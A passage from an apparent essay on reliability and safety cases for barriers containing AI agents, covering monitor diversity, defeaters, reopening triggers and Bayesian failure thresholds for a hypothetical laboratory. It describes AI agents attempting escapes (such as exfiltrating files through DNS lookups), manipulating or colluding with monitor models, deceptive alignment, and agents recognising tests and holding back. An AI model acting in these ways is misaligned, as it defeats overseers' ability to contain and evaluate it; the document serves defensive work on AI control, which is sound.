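Knight and Leveson are careful not to generalize too far from their experiment. They used one small problem, and most of the students had worked as programmers for less than a year. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, so it may still be worthwhile.

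The high cost of writing a program several times limited interest in the method. Language models have now made extra versions cheap, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the method again. A laboratory could have a model write five versions of its firewall software in an afternoon, but the same mistake about networks could appear in all five if one model wrote them.

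Later testing can also make separate versions more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging improves each version but may reduce the diversity between them. If the laboratory ran the same red-team attacks against two monitors and fixed each monitor to catch the attacks it had missed, both would improve, but they might then both miss the same remaining attacks.

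### Why hard cases spoil the multiplication

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs could fail together even though their authors never met. For each input x, they define θ(x) as the proportion of all the programs that people might write to the specification that would fail on x. It is a measure of how difficult the input is. If two programs are chosen at random, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

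chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input that occurs in practice is equally difficult. Otherwise the programs fail together more often than multiplying their failure probabilities predicts. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins, connected only by the conditions in which they are tossed. Each comes up tails 40% of the time under one set of conditions and 60% under another. If the two sets of conditions are equally likely, each coin gives tails half the time overall, but both give tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25.

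The effect is much larger when a few cases are very hard. Suppose the laboratory has two separately designed monitors, and each misses half of the hardest 1% of escapes but only 0.5% of the rest. Each has an overall PFD of about 0.01. The chance that both miss the same escape is:

(0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5) + (0.99 × 0.005 × 0.005) ≈ 0.0025

Multiplying the two PFDs would have given 0.0001, which is 25 times too low. This error can be large even when the PFDs are low, because its size depends on how unevenly the failures are spread.

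In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented examples, five programs that vote are about 100 times as reliable as one. If the programs failed independently, they would be more than 100,000 times as reliable. Voting can even do harm on some inputs. If 60% of programmers would get an input wrong, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely. The same could happen to a panel of AI monitors that votes on whether to stop a job. The laboratory can avoid this by letting any one monitor stop the job, but it will then get more false alarms.

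### Pairing a complex barrier with a simple one

One way around the problem of hard cases comes from the Sizewell B reactor. Its software-based protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was fault-free, and it was required to have a probability of failure on demand no worse than 0.001. The hardwired secondary system does much less. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, suggest that a channel this simple might have no design faults at all. They call it "possibly perfect" and ask assessors to estimate the probability that it is imperfect, rather than how often it fails.

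Either channel can shut down the reactor, so the system fails only if the complex channel fails and the simple channel is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect simple channel, which is that it fails every time the complex one does. Whether it contains a fault is a fixed fact about its design and does not depend on which demand has just occurred. A hard demand may defeat the complex channel, but it cannot put a fault into the simple one. The PFD of the pair is therefore no greater than:

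PFD of the complex channel × probability that the simple channel is imperfect

Assessors do not know either number for certain, and one mistake could make both estimates too low. For instance, the designers of both channels may have misunderstood what the reactor needs. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a separate probability, C, that some common cause defeats the whole system. With their suggested values of 0.00001 for C, 0.001 for the complex channel's PFD and 0.01 for the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, the result is:

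0.00001 + (0.001 × 0.01) = 0.00002

If engineers improved both channels until their figures were 0.0001, the product would fall to one in 100 million, but the total would stay at about 0.00001 because of C. The paper also acknowledges that there is little experience in estimating a probability of imperfection. If a test of the finished simple channel reveals a design fault, the claim of perfection no longer holds and the operator has to replace the channel.

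A laboratory could use this argument for an AI-based monitor, the complex barrier, paired with the small device that opens the contactor when it detects any signal on a cable that should carry none. An agent that searches for weak points may find a trick that works on the monitor and repeat it, which would bring the monitor's PFD close to 1. Searching cannot defeat a device that has no flaw. If there were a 1% chance that the device was flawed, the pair's PFD would be at most 0.01 plus C, even with the monitor completely defeated. Few other arguments in this field hold up so well against a deliberate attacker. But the calculation leaves out physical breakdowns, so the laboratory has to add the chance that the contactor's contacts have welded shut.

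The simple channel must also be able to act without the complex channel's agreement. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks supplying them were empty, although other tanks held fuel. The computer controlling fuel transfer was giving the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel levels and could raise an alarm, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that alarm unless both fuel computers had failed, and it did not count them as failed. Littlewood and Rushby think this rule was probably meant to avoid false alarms. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

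### Monitors from the same model family

A developer that wants an AI model to monitor its agents will often find it cheapest to use another model from the same family. The two may share a base model and training data, which, on Eckhardt and Lee's account, is a reason to expect them to find the same cases hard. If an agent does not recognise that a piece of code is dangerous, the monitor may not either. A text that manipulates one may also manipulate the other, and the two might cooperate against the people who run them.

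Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, discuss a similar arrangement called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model rates another's answers during training. It can work even when both models come from the same starting point, so a monitor from the same family can still have some value. But they say it could fail if the models collude, or if a sudden jump in capability leaves the model being rated well ahead of its rater.

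Dung and Mai's paper is about methods of training a model to behave well, which they call alignment techniques. Developers increasingly rely on several at once. Ten techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they always failed together. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. The three techniques that are easiest to add to current training (human feedback, AI feedback and supervision of a strong model by a weaker one) were all vulnerable to the same five conditions. One of these is deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims. Another is that checking an answer may be no easier than producing it.

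Other combinations looked better. Debate, in which two models argue before a judge, might expose a deceptive model but could fail if the debaters colluded. Representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity directly, had nearly the opposite weaknesses. Both still depend on good behaviour in training carrying over to new situations. The paper presents these as exploratory judgements from theory, and it gives no probabilities from which to calculate a β.

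It still matters for barrier claims, even though Dung and Mai leave monitoring out of their comparison. The laboratory's figure of ten escape attempts a year depends on the restraint that its agents learned in training. A monitor from the same family probably learned its own good behaviour in the same way. If that training failed in both, the agents might make 1,000 attempts a year while the monitor missed half of the escapes:

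1,000 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.5 harmful events a year

The laboratory should therefore compare candidate monitors on the escapes that get past isolation. Suppose a same-family monitor misses 1% of all staged escapes but 10% of those that get past isolation, while a weaker model from another company misses 3% and 5% respectively. Choosing the weaker model would halve the expected harm, from 0.001 to 0.0005 a year, despite its higher PFD. Dung and Mai similarly advise researchers to often prefer a technique with a higher failure rate if it fails in different circumstances from the rest.

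Even models from different companies may have learned from much the same text. A device that counts packets on a cable is more clearly diverse because it does not read text, so an agent cannot manipulate it with words.

### When another barrier makes things worse

The political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons, argued in 2004 that adding redundancy can reduce safety. An extra part may itself cause an accident. In 1966, a metal plate that designers had added to the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Sagan also argued that redundancy can make people less careful. Guards may be less alert if they think other guards will notice an intruder, and managers who believe they have more protection may take more risk. Hiring more guards also increases the chance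 that one of them is working for an adversary.

Engineers recognise the mechanical part of this objection. ONR notes that each additional relief valve is one more that could open when it shouldn't, and Knight and Leveson point out that adding components can make a system less reliable overall.

The human part could easily affect the laboratory. Suppose it adds a second monitor, and the chance that both miss an escape is 0.0025, as in the earlier example, compared with 0.01 for one monitor alone. The second monitor doubles the number of false alarms. If staff had acted on every alarm before but now dismiss one genuine alarm in 50, the PFD of the whole arrangement becomes:

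1 − (0.9975 × 0.98) ≈ 0.022

The laboratory would have been safer with one monitor. The new monitor also needs access to the agents' logs and perhaps the power to stop their jobs, so an agent that took control of it would gain both. Sagan's disloyal guard poses the same kind of risk.

These are costs to weigh against the benefits, and Sagan did not claim that redundancy never works. Diversity has a good record in some places. Littlewood and Rushby note that Airbus flight control systems with diverse software have had enormous operational use with apparently no critical failure. Their method counts unwanted shutdowns as well as missed ones, so an engineer can check whether a second channel reduces the total risk. The laboratory would therefore need to measure how staff respond to alarms after the second monitor is installed, or let the monitors stop jobs automatically and accept the lost work.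 Managers' behaviour is harder to measure. If they treat the second monitor as a reason to run ten times as many agents, the demand rate will probably rise tenfold. Even if staff still act on every alarm, the expected harm will then be two and a half times what it was with one monitor, because the second monitor only cuts the share of escapes that are missed to a quarter of its previous level.

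## Which findings should reopen the claim

After the hypothetical laboratory accepts its claim about network isolation, it keeps learning about the barrier. An agent may escape, another company may report an escape, or engineers may find a bug in the script that recorded the original test results. Only some of these findings should make the laboratory stop relying on the claim. The people who decide will usually be under pressure to keep the agents running, so it is better to set the rules beforehand.

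### Defeaters

In Assurance 2.0, the method behind the external review of Google DeepMind's safety case, a defeater is a reason to doubt any part of a case. It can contradict the claim, or it can remove the grounds for believing the claim without showing that it is false.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater gives a reason why the claim might be false, an undermining defeater gives a reason to distrust the evidence, and an undercutting defeater exposes a flaw in the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. An escape rebuts the laboratory's claim about isolation. A bug in the recording script undermines the evidence. Choosing the test attacks by guesswork undercuts the step from the test results to a PFD. The type of defeater affects the remedy. An escape may require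 rebuilding the firewall, while a bug in the script may only require running the tests again.

A claim in Assurance 2.0 can be true, false or unsupported. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) treats a claim as unsupported as soon as someone attaches a doubt, or defeater, to it, even one as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". Every claim that depends on it also becomes unsupported, up to the top of the case. If an investigation refutes the doubt, the claim returns to its previous status. If it confirms the doubt, the developer has to change the argument and perhaps the system, or justify accepting the flaw as insignificant.

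A confirmed doubt shows that a claim is false only if the doubt is the exact negation of the claim. Even then, the higher-level claims that the false claim supported become unsupported but may still be true. Suppose the laboratory argues that its cluster is acceptably safe because isolation has a PFD of 0.001 and monitoring has a PFD of 0.01. If isolation is much less reliable than that, the argument fails, but the cluster might still be acceptably safe, for example because its agents rarely try to escape.

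Reopening a barrier claim has the same effect as marking it unsupported. The laboratory can stop relying on the barrier without proving that it is bad.

This rule would be hard to apply literally to a running cluster. Bloomfield and colleagues expect active defeaters to appear briefly while people write or assess a case, when a doubt creates little more than extra work. During operation, the rule would let anyone with a vague suspicion stop the laboratory's work, and managers would soon learn to discourage people from raising suspicions. A workable compromise is to list in advance the kinds of finding that reopen a claim at once. Any vaguer doubt gets an owner and a deadline, and it reopens the claim if nobody has refuted it by then.

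### Finding and ranking defeaters

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), the method's manifesto, called for a systematic and documented search for defeaters, similar to the hazard analysis engineers perform on a system. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, worked out how an AI developer could do this. They start from the worry that people who write a safety case for their own product want it to succeed. To show that a model lacks a dangerous skill, for example, they may choose a test it is likely to fail.

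Their remedy is a series of adversarial reviews. The team that writes the case first attacks it in regular sessions, partly by imagining that the case has failed and asking for the most likely reason. Colleagues who did not work on the case then look for more defeaters, and outsiders do the same after them. The team revises the case after each round. Barrett and colleagues cite an external review of a missile defence system, in which the reviewers found a risk of inadvertent launch. One participant attributed the finding partly to the reviewers having no wish to confirm that the system was safe.

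The safety case that Barrett and colleagues examine includes a claim close to a barrier claim, that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the model offline within seven days. This allows one day for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for the shutdown. They assigned invented confidence levels of 60% to 90% to the seven components of the argument and multiplied them, which gave only about 17% confidence in the claim. To reach 95%, each component would need about 99.3%. The calculation assumes that the components are independent and all necessary, and Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such high figures.

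Because a team can't investigate every doubt at once, they also propose an order. Doubts about the logic of the argument come before all others, followed by doubts that would force the widest changes if confirmed. The team scores the rest:

score = (probability that the doubt is right + effect on confidence) ÷ effort to resolve it

Each term can be weighted. In their example, a doubt about whether monitoring would notice an attack in time scores (0.75 + 0.08) ÷ 0.6 = 1.38. A doubt about whether the developer would take the model offline in time scores (0.65 + 0.03) ÷ 0.8 = 0.85. The team investigates the monitoring doubt first because its score is higher.

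To estimate the probabilities, Barrett and colleagues asked 50 copies of a small OpenAI language model, showed them a summary of the answers, and repeated the question for up to five rounds. Seven of the eight doubts they tested received estimates between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the doubt that developers have incentives not to shut a model down. Repeated runs gave similar answers, which shows only that the method is consistent. The method was better calibrated than a public forecasting site on a selected set of forecasting questions, but this is weak evidence of how well it estimates doubts of this kind.

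Dividing by effort makes sense for a team finishing a safety case before launch, because it clears many doubts quickly. It is a poor guide once agents are running, because a serious doubt that takes months to resolve would rank low while the danger continued. A laboratory could instead rank doubts about its barriers by the harm they would imply. The hypothetical laboratory should expect 0.1 harmful events a year if it gives isolation no credit, and 0.01 if it gives monitoring no credit. A doubt about isolation with a 10% chance of being right therefore adds about 0.01 harmful events a year, twice as many as a doubt about monitoring with a 50% chance. Effort should affect when the investigation finishes, but not whether the laboratory keeps relying on the barrier in the meantime.

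### Eight findings

| Finding | Premise it strikes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Failure on a real demand | The PFD | An agent sends a file out of the cluster inside DNS lookups |
| Failure in a test | The PFD | Staff press the power-cut button and the servers stay on |
| Precursor caught by a later barrier | The PFD of the barrier that failed | Monitoring stops an agent that has already passed the firewall |
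| More or different demands than assumed | The demand rate, or the mix of demands behind the PFD | The firewall blocks 200 attempts in a year instead of ten |
| Change in model capability, tools or configuration | A validity condition | Staff let agents install software from an outside source |
| Newly found shared dependency | Independence | The firewall and the monitor turn out to use the same login service |
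| Unsound evidence | The step from the test results to the PFD | The test agents recognised the test and held back |
| Failure of the same kind of barrier elsewhere | The design argument | Another company's agents escape through the same model of firewall |

When a barrier faces a real demand, staff should judge whether it failed against the function written in the claim, so even one harmless message that gets out of the cluster counts as a failure. If the agent used a route that nobody had thought of, the designers' list of ways the barrier could fail was incomplete, and the laboratory has to re-examine the design argument as well as the PFD.

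If a proof test finds the contactor's contacts welded shut, they may have been welded since the day after the last successful test. Staff therefore also need to find out whether anything happened in that period that cutting the power should have stopped. In a series of trials, a single failure removes the support for the PFD. After fixing the fault, engineers have to start the series again, rather than repeat only the failed trial and report a clean series.

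Precursors, such as OpenAI's September incident, are easy to dismiss because the outcome was good. With a PFD of 0.01 for monitoring, the laboratory would see about 100 escapes, on average, for each one that caused harm. If it waited for harm before questioning isolation, it would ignore the evidence from all the earlier escapes that monitoring caught.

The space shuttle Challenger was lost after a long series of such events. Two rubber rings sealed each joint in the shuttle's booster rockets. On several earlier flights, hot gas had damaged or leaked past the first ring, but the joint had held. Managers took this as a sign that the joint had a margin of safety. In January 1986 both rings in one joint failed, and all seven people on board died.

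The team that runs the firewall may see 200 blocked attempts as a good year, even though the expected harm is then 20 times the figure in the safety case. Someone therefore has to count the blocked attempts and record enough about each to tell a software installer's accidental request from an agent looking for a way out.

Unlike most of the other findings, a change in the model or its surroundings is usually something the laboratory causes, so it can re-examine the claim before the change takes effect. Some changes don't involve a new model name. Staff might give the same model more computing power or better tools, or let it run for 24 hours when the isolation tests lasted eight.

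When two barriers share a dependency, the claim about each may still look sound to its owner, so somebody has to be responsible for the claim that the barriers are independent. Barrett and colleagues' checklist includes a question about whether the assumptions in separate safety cases are compatible. Answering it is one way to find such problems before an agent does.

### When good test results stop counting

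Evidence can also turn out to be worth less than it seemed. Assurance 2.0 asks how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. One measure that Bloomfield and colleagues give for this is:

log (P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false))

A large positive value supports the claim, a large negative value contradicts it, and a value near zero means the evidence does neither.

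Suppose the laboratory ran 2,995 escape tests without an escape. If the agents were really trying, a barrier with a PFD of 0.01 would have about a one in 12 trillion chance of stopping them every time, so the result is strong evidence against a PFD that high. Then someone reads the agents' reasoning and finds that they knew they were in a test and decided not to try to escape. Such agents would stay inside whether the barrier was good or bad. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore 1, its logarithm is zero, and the tests provide no evidence about the barrier's reliability.

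The claim is now unsupported, although the barrier may be as reliable as before. If the agents recognised the test in only 40% of the runs, the laboratory might keep the other 1,797, which would support a PFD of about 0.0017 at 95% confidence. But it would have to be sure it had found all the affected runs, and an agent may recognise a test without writing that down. Rerunning the tests in a more realistic setting would be safer.

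### News from other laboratories

How far another organisation's failure applies to the laboratory's barrier depends on what the two barriers have in common. If both use the same version of the same product, they share its flaws. Barriers from different suppliers can still share a design idea or an assumption. For example, if another company's agents escaped through a server that supplied approved software packages, the laboratory should check its own package server, even if it runs different code.

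Outsiders often lack the details they need to decide whether a break-in at another company should reopen a claim. The company may publish only a general description, at least until it has repaired the weakness. Under Assurance 2.0, the laboratory's claim remains unsupported as long as nobody can refute the doubt, so reopening it after every vague report would be severe. A reasonable rule is to reopen the claim and ask the other company for more detail if the report describes a way past the barrier that the laboratory's safety case doesn't already rule out, or if the report is too vague to tell and the safety case relies heavily on the barrier.

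### What should not reopen a claim

A PFD of 0.01 allows for some failures, so if monitoring misses one of 100 staged escapes, the result is consistent with the claim. A laboratory that reopened the claim after every such miss would be demanding a PFD of zero. However, a single miss is enough to reopen the claim if the claim did not allow for that kind of failure. For example, the laboratory may have accepted that monitoring will miss an escape when logs arrive late. If an agent instead persuaded the monitor to ignore what it saw, the laboratory would have no reason to think this will happen only once in 100 escapes.

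Staff still need to record the failures that don't reopen the claim, since a series of them may show that the true failure rate is too high. They also need to list the accepted kinds of failure in advance. Otherwise they could too easily decide afterwards that a failure was expected.

The failure of an uncredited barrier should not reopen a barrier claim either. If the laboratory uses a sandbox every day but gives it no credit, the safety case makes no claim about the sandbox. But an uncredited barrier can affect other figures. The laboratory may have based its rate of ten escape attempts a year on the connections that agents tried to open after getting out of the sandbox. A weaker sandbox then means more attempts on the network isolation, and the laboratory has to reopen the demand rate.

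Assurance 2.0 also lets a developer accept some doubts permanently. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, call these residual doubts and treat them as insignificant when assessing the rest of the argument. The developer must justify each one by showing that the chance of having misjudged it, combined with the worst possible consequence, is below some threshold of concern. Raising an accepted doubt again is a reason to reopen the claim only if there is new evidence for it.

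This is difficult to apply to new kinds of attack. Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer may rely on monitoring because nobody can predict what a novel attack will look like. If there is a doubt about the monitoring, the developer has to estimate the risk from attacks that nobody can describe. Such a doubt is therefore hard to justify accepting permanently for a barrier against capable agents.

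### Setting triggers in advance

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving vehicles, requires safety performance indicators, which are metrics with thresholds, each attached to a particular claim in the safety case. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes their purpose as using data from operation to detect when a safety measure planned during design may not be working. A count of escape attempts on a dashboard becomes a safety performance indicator only when the laboratory sets a threshold for it and names the claim that the threshold affects.

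For the claim about network isolation, some of the indicators might be:

| What the claim assumes | What to measure | When to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| No machine in the cluster has its own internet connection | Connections found by a nightly scan | Any connection |
| A gap in the firewall lasts no more than a day | Time since the last complete scan | More than 24 hours |
| No agent is better at hacking than the test agents | Score on a fixed set of hacking tasks | Any score above theirs |
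| No agent runs for more than eight hours | Length of the longest run | More than eight hours |
| Isolation and monitoring share no login service | Services listed in both configurations | Any shared login service |
| Agents make about ten escape attempts a year | Blocked and successful attempts | A count set in advance |

*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) treats a claim as false once its indicator crosses the threshold. That is right if the indicator measures the claim itself, such as the number of escapes, but too strong for most of the indicators in the table. A scan that runs 30 hours late removes a reason to believe that the firewall has no gap, but it doesn't prove that there is one, so the claim becomes unsupported rather than false. The practical effect is the same at first, but the laboratory will need different evidence to restore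 the claim.

Missing data should reopen a claim too. If the nightly scan crashes, it finds no unauthorised connections, and the dashboard may look the same as when the scan runs and finds none. The laboratory can treat a missing result as a crossed threshold, so that the indicator fails closed. It should also collect the data where the agents cannot alter it.

Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli extended the idea in 2015 with dynamic safety cases. Engineers identify the points where a case is most uncertain, monitor data that bear on them, analyse how the data affect confidence in the argument, and respond. Rules written in advance connect a condition to an action, such as removing part of the argument or assigning an engineer to review some evidence. In the laboratory, a rule might have software mark the isolation claim as unsupported and notify the claim's owner if any agent scores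 higher on the hacking tasks than the test agents did.

In 2024 Carmen Cârlan and colleagues extended this approach to frontier AI. Their proposed system links the claims in a safety case to safety performance indicators and partly automates revising the case when the AI system or its setting changes. They demonstrated it on a safety case template for offensive cyber capabilities. They stress that the initial argument still has to be correct.

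Some of the eight findings are much easier to detect automatically than others. Software can compare a count with a limit or detect a new entry in a configuration file. It is less likely to detect that a test was unrealistic, or that another company's incident involved the same assumption, so people still have to look for these. Updating the safety case also doesn't help by itself if the agents keep running.

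### Duties to update in Europe and at OpenAI

Some developers have also committed in writing to revisit their arguments. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Before a signatory places one of the most capable models on the market, it gives the EU's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. The report must justify why the most serious risks are acceptable and state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, which are in effect its validity conditions.

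The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code's examples include one of the named conditions occurring, a material change in the model's capabilities, tools or use, a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one, and developments that cast doubt on earlier evaluations. The signatory must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

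This covers several of the eight findings. A near miss can count as a precursor, an incident with a similar model may count as a failure elsewhere, and an evaluation that the model recognised as a test counts as unsound evidence. The Code's examples don't include a rise in demands or a newly found dependency. The Code comes closest to addressing barriers in a separate rule, which requires the company to reassess its overall safety framework if, for instance, its safety or security measures have become materially less effective. It doesn't give a figure for what is material.

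OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company intends to comply with the Code and a Californian law on frontier AI. OpenAI (2026) says its older Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. Under the new framework, OpenAI documents the foreseeable conditions under which its justification may fail. For models subject to the AI Act, it will update the Model Report after a new risk assessment if something has materially undermined the basis for accepting the risks. Its three examples are a material change in capabilities through further training, a riskier use or integration of the model, and a serious incident. The examples do not include the Code's near misses, but OpenAI does not present them as a complete list.

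OpenAI will also decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will consider an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. None of these exceptions depends on the condition of the barriers. If a firewall deteriorated while the model stayed the same, the six-monthly check could end without an update, and OpenAI would have to rely on someone noticing the deterioration in another way. The exception for an upcoming release saves the company from writing a report that will soon be out of date, but it applies when the stronger model probably already exists and may be running inside the company.

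The framework is vague about barriers in other ways. It mentions a sandbox only in a table of security measures, which states under "Insider threats" that OpenAI runs models in a sandbox with restricted outbound traffic by default. It does not connect this sandbox with its section on loss of control, give a failure rate for it, or list any event that would lead the company to stop trusting it. The framework also applies mainly to OpenAI's released models. It covers internal use in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around oversight, but if an unreleased model escaped during training, OpenAI might not have to change any Model Report.

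OpenAI's September guidelines for training, with their rule on pausing affected runs, are much closer to what a barrier claim needs than the Code and the framework, whose duties mostly concern documents. The Code requires a company to restrict the model or add safeguards if it concludes that its risks are no longer acceptable, but neither the Code nor the framework requires it to stop relying on a doubtful barrier while it investigates.

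Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, reported criticism that companies' safety policies had no clear mechanism for regular updates. He proposed that companies commit to writing safety cases at set points in a model's development and use what they learn to revise both their safety measures and the policy itself. The Code now requires some regular updating. Under its existing rules, a developer could list its barriers' validity conditions among the conditions under which the Model Report's justification would fail. An agent's escape from the cluster, or the discovery that two barriers share a login service, would then be a stated reason to update the report.

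## How many failures are too many

The laboratory should set in advance the number of failures at which it will reopen a barrier claim, as it should for its other triggers. The calculation starts from the claimed probability of failure on demand (PFD), but must also allow for the chance that the argument behind that PFD is wrong.

### Counting failures against the claim

If a barrier has a PFD of p and faces n independent demands, the chance of exactly k failures is:

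C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the n demands fail. For network isolation, with a PFD of 0.001 and 100 demands, the chance of no failure is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90.5%. The chance of exactly one is 100 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹⁹, or 9.1%, which leaves about 0.5% for two or more. So a barrier that is as reliable as claimed still has a 9.5% chance of failing at least once in 100 demands.

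The same formula shows how often each possible threshold would catch a barrier that is worse than claimed:

| Reopen after, in 100 demands | True PFD 0.001 (claim is right) | True PFD 0.01 | True PFD 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Two failures | 0.5% | 26% | over 99.9% |
| Three failures | 0.02% | 8% | 99.8% |

A threshold of two failures almost never reopens a sound claim, but it misses a tenfold error about three times in four.

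At ten demands a year, the laboratory would need ten years to collect 100. If it accepts a 5% risk of reopening a sound claim, a single failure within the first 51 demands is enough to reopen it, and so are two failures within the first 355. Using both rules raises the risk to about 9%, because a sound barrier could meet either one by chance.

The laboratory can set a limit on the number of demands in a similar way. If agents make an average of ten independent escape attempts a year, 19 or more will occur in fewer than one year in 100. If the true average has doubled to 20, the count will reach 19 in about 62% of years. But attempts tend to come in clusters, so the laboratory may again need to count a whole run as one demand, both when setting this limit and when calculating the PFD.

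### When one failure is enough

These thresholds depend on how surprising the failures would be if the claim were true, but not on how likely the claim was to be true before the failures were seen. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, includes that initial probability.

Suppose the engineers are 95% sure that their argument is right and isolation has a PFD of 0.001. They give the remaining 5% to the possibility that the argument is wrong, perhaps because they overlooked a route out of the cluster, and that the PFD is 0.1. Then isolation fails on its first demand. The rule is:

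P(wrong, given a failure) = P(wrong) × P(failure if wrong) ÷ P(failure)

It is easier to follow with whole numbers. Imagine 100,000 laboratories with equally good reasons for the same claim:

- In 95,000 of them the argument is right, and one barrier in 1,000 fails on the first demand. That makes 95 failures.
- In the other 5,000 the argument is wrong, and one barrier in ten fails. That makes 500 failures.
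- Of the 595 laboratories that see a failure, 500 have a wrong argument, which is 84%.

The laboratory can't tell which of the 595 it is, so its belief that the argument is wrong should rise from 5% to 84%. Its expected PFD is the average of the two possible values, weighted by the new beliefs:

(0.84 × 0.1) + (0.16 × 0.001) ≈ 0.084

With monitoring unchanged and independent, the expected harm goes from the claimed once in 10,000 years to about once in 120.

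The argument is less likely to be wrong if the barrier worked on earlier demands before it failed. Of the 95,000 sound barriers, about 93,120 would get through 20 demands without a failure, and 93 of those would fail on the next one. Of the 5,000 unsound barriers, 608 would get through 20 demands, and 61 of those would fail on the next one. If a barrier fails after 20 successes, the chance that the argument is wrong is therefore 61 ÷ 154, or about 40%.

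| What the laboratory has seen | Belief that the argument is wrong | Expected PFD |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% | 0.006 |
| A failure on the first demand | 84% | 0.084 |
| 20 successes | 0.6% | 0.0016 |
| 20 successes, then a failure | 40% | 0.040 |
| 20 successes, then two failures | 98% | 0.099 |

Even before the first demand, the expected PFD is six times the claimed figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% doubt. A failure is 100 times as likely if the argument is wrong, while a success is only about 10% less likely, so it takes about 44 successes to offset one failure. Each success must come from a separate demand, not from repeating the same blocked request.

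The engineers chose both the 5% starting doubt and the PFD of 0.1 if the argument is wrong, and there is no agreed way to measure either. If they had started with a doubt of 1%, a failure on the first demand would raise it to 50%. If they had kept the 5% but used a PFD of 0.01, the same failure would raise the doubt to 34%. The results differ widely, but in every case one early failure turns a small doubt into a serious one. The laboratory should write down both numbers when it accepts the claim, because nobody will choose them impartially after an escape.

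### A model that only adjusts the rate

Industrial engineers also use Bayes' rule, but usually to revise a failure rate and not to question the argument for it. Hauge and Lundteigen (2008), in *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase*, give a widely applicable formula. They wrote the guidelines at SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, for the oil and gas industry. A safety instrumented system consists of sensors, control logic and devices such as valves, and it acts automatically when a process becomes dangerous. After x dangerous hidden failures in t hours of service, the revised failure rate is:

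(γ + x) ÷ (α + t)

The numbers γ and α represent what engineers believed at the design stage, as if they had already seen γ failures in α hours. By default, γ is 1 and α is 1 divided by the design rate, so a design rate of one failure per million hours counts as one failure already seen in a million hours.

For the laboratory's isolation, the equivalent starting point is one failure in 1,000 demands. If isolation fails on its first demand, the revised PFD is:

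(1 + 1) ÷ (1,000 + 1) ≈ 0.002

The model that allowed for a wrong argument gave 0.084, which is 42 times the rate-only model's figure. The figures differ because the rate-only model assigns most of its probability to PFDs close to 0.001 and practically none to a PFD of 0.1. One failure can therefore raise its estimate somewhat, but not to the level that would be expected if the engineers had misunderstood the barrier.

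A more confident starting point makes this worse. Suppose the laboratory treats its design work as equivalent to 10,000 demands with ten failures. The PFD is still 0.001, but now isolation turns out to be broken and lets through ten of the first 100 attempts. The revised PFD is:

(10 + 10) ÷ (10,000 + 100) ≈ 0.002

One attempt in ten is getting past the barrier, but the official estimate of its probability of failure has only doubled. If failures continued at that rate, the estimate would not reach 0.05 until the 9,800th demand, after 980 years.

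Hauge and Lundteigen guard against part of this problem. Their formula for α uses a second, deliberately pessimistic estimate of the failure rate, which must be at least twice the design rate and never below a fixed minimum of 5 failures in 10 million hours. For a component with a design rate of one failure per 100 million hours, the fixed minimum reduces the service needed before experience counts as much as the design estimate from some 10,000 years to less than five. A single failure in the first year would then raise the estimated rate about 2,000-fold, instead of doubling it.

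A laboratory that prefers a rate-only model could also limit how much weight it gives its design argument. But the model would still count every failure the same way, whether an agent got past the barrier during a known outage or found a route that the designers had thought impossible.

### Thresholds on Norwegian oil platforms

The rate-only approach makes more sense for equipment that an operator owns in large numbers. Hauge and Lundteigen group similar components and set a target for each group, equal to the number of dangerous hidden failures that the design rate predicts. For 500 smoke detectors with a design rate of one failure per million hours, the annual target is:

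500 × 8,760 hours × 0.000001 ≈ 4

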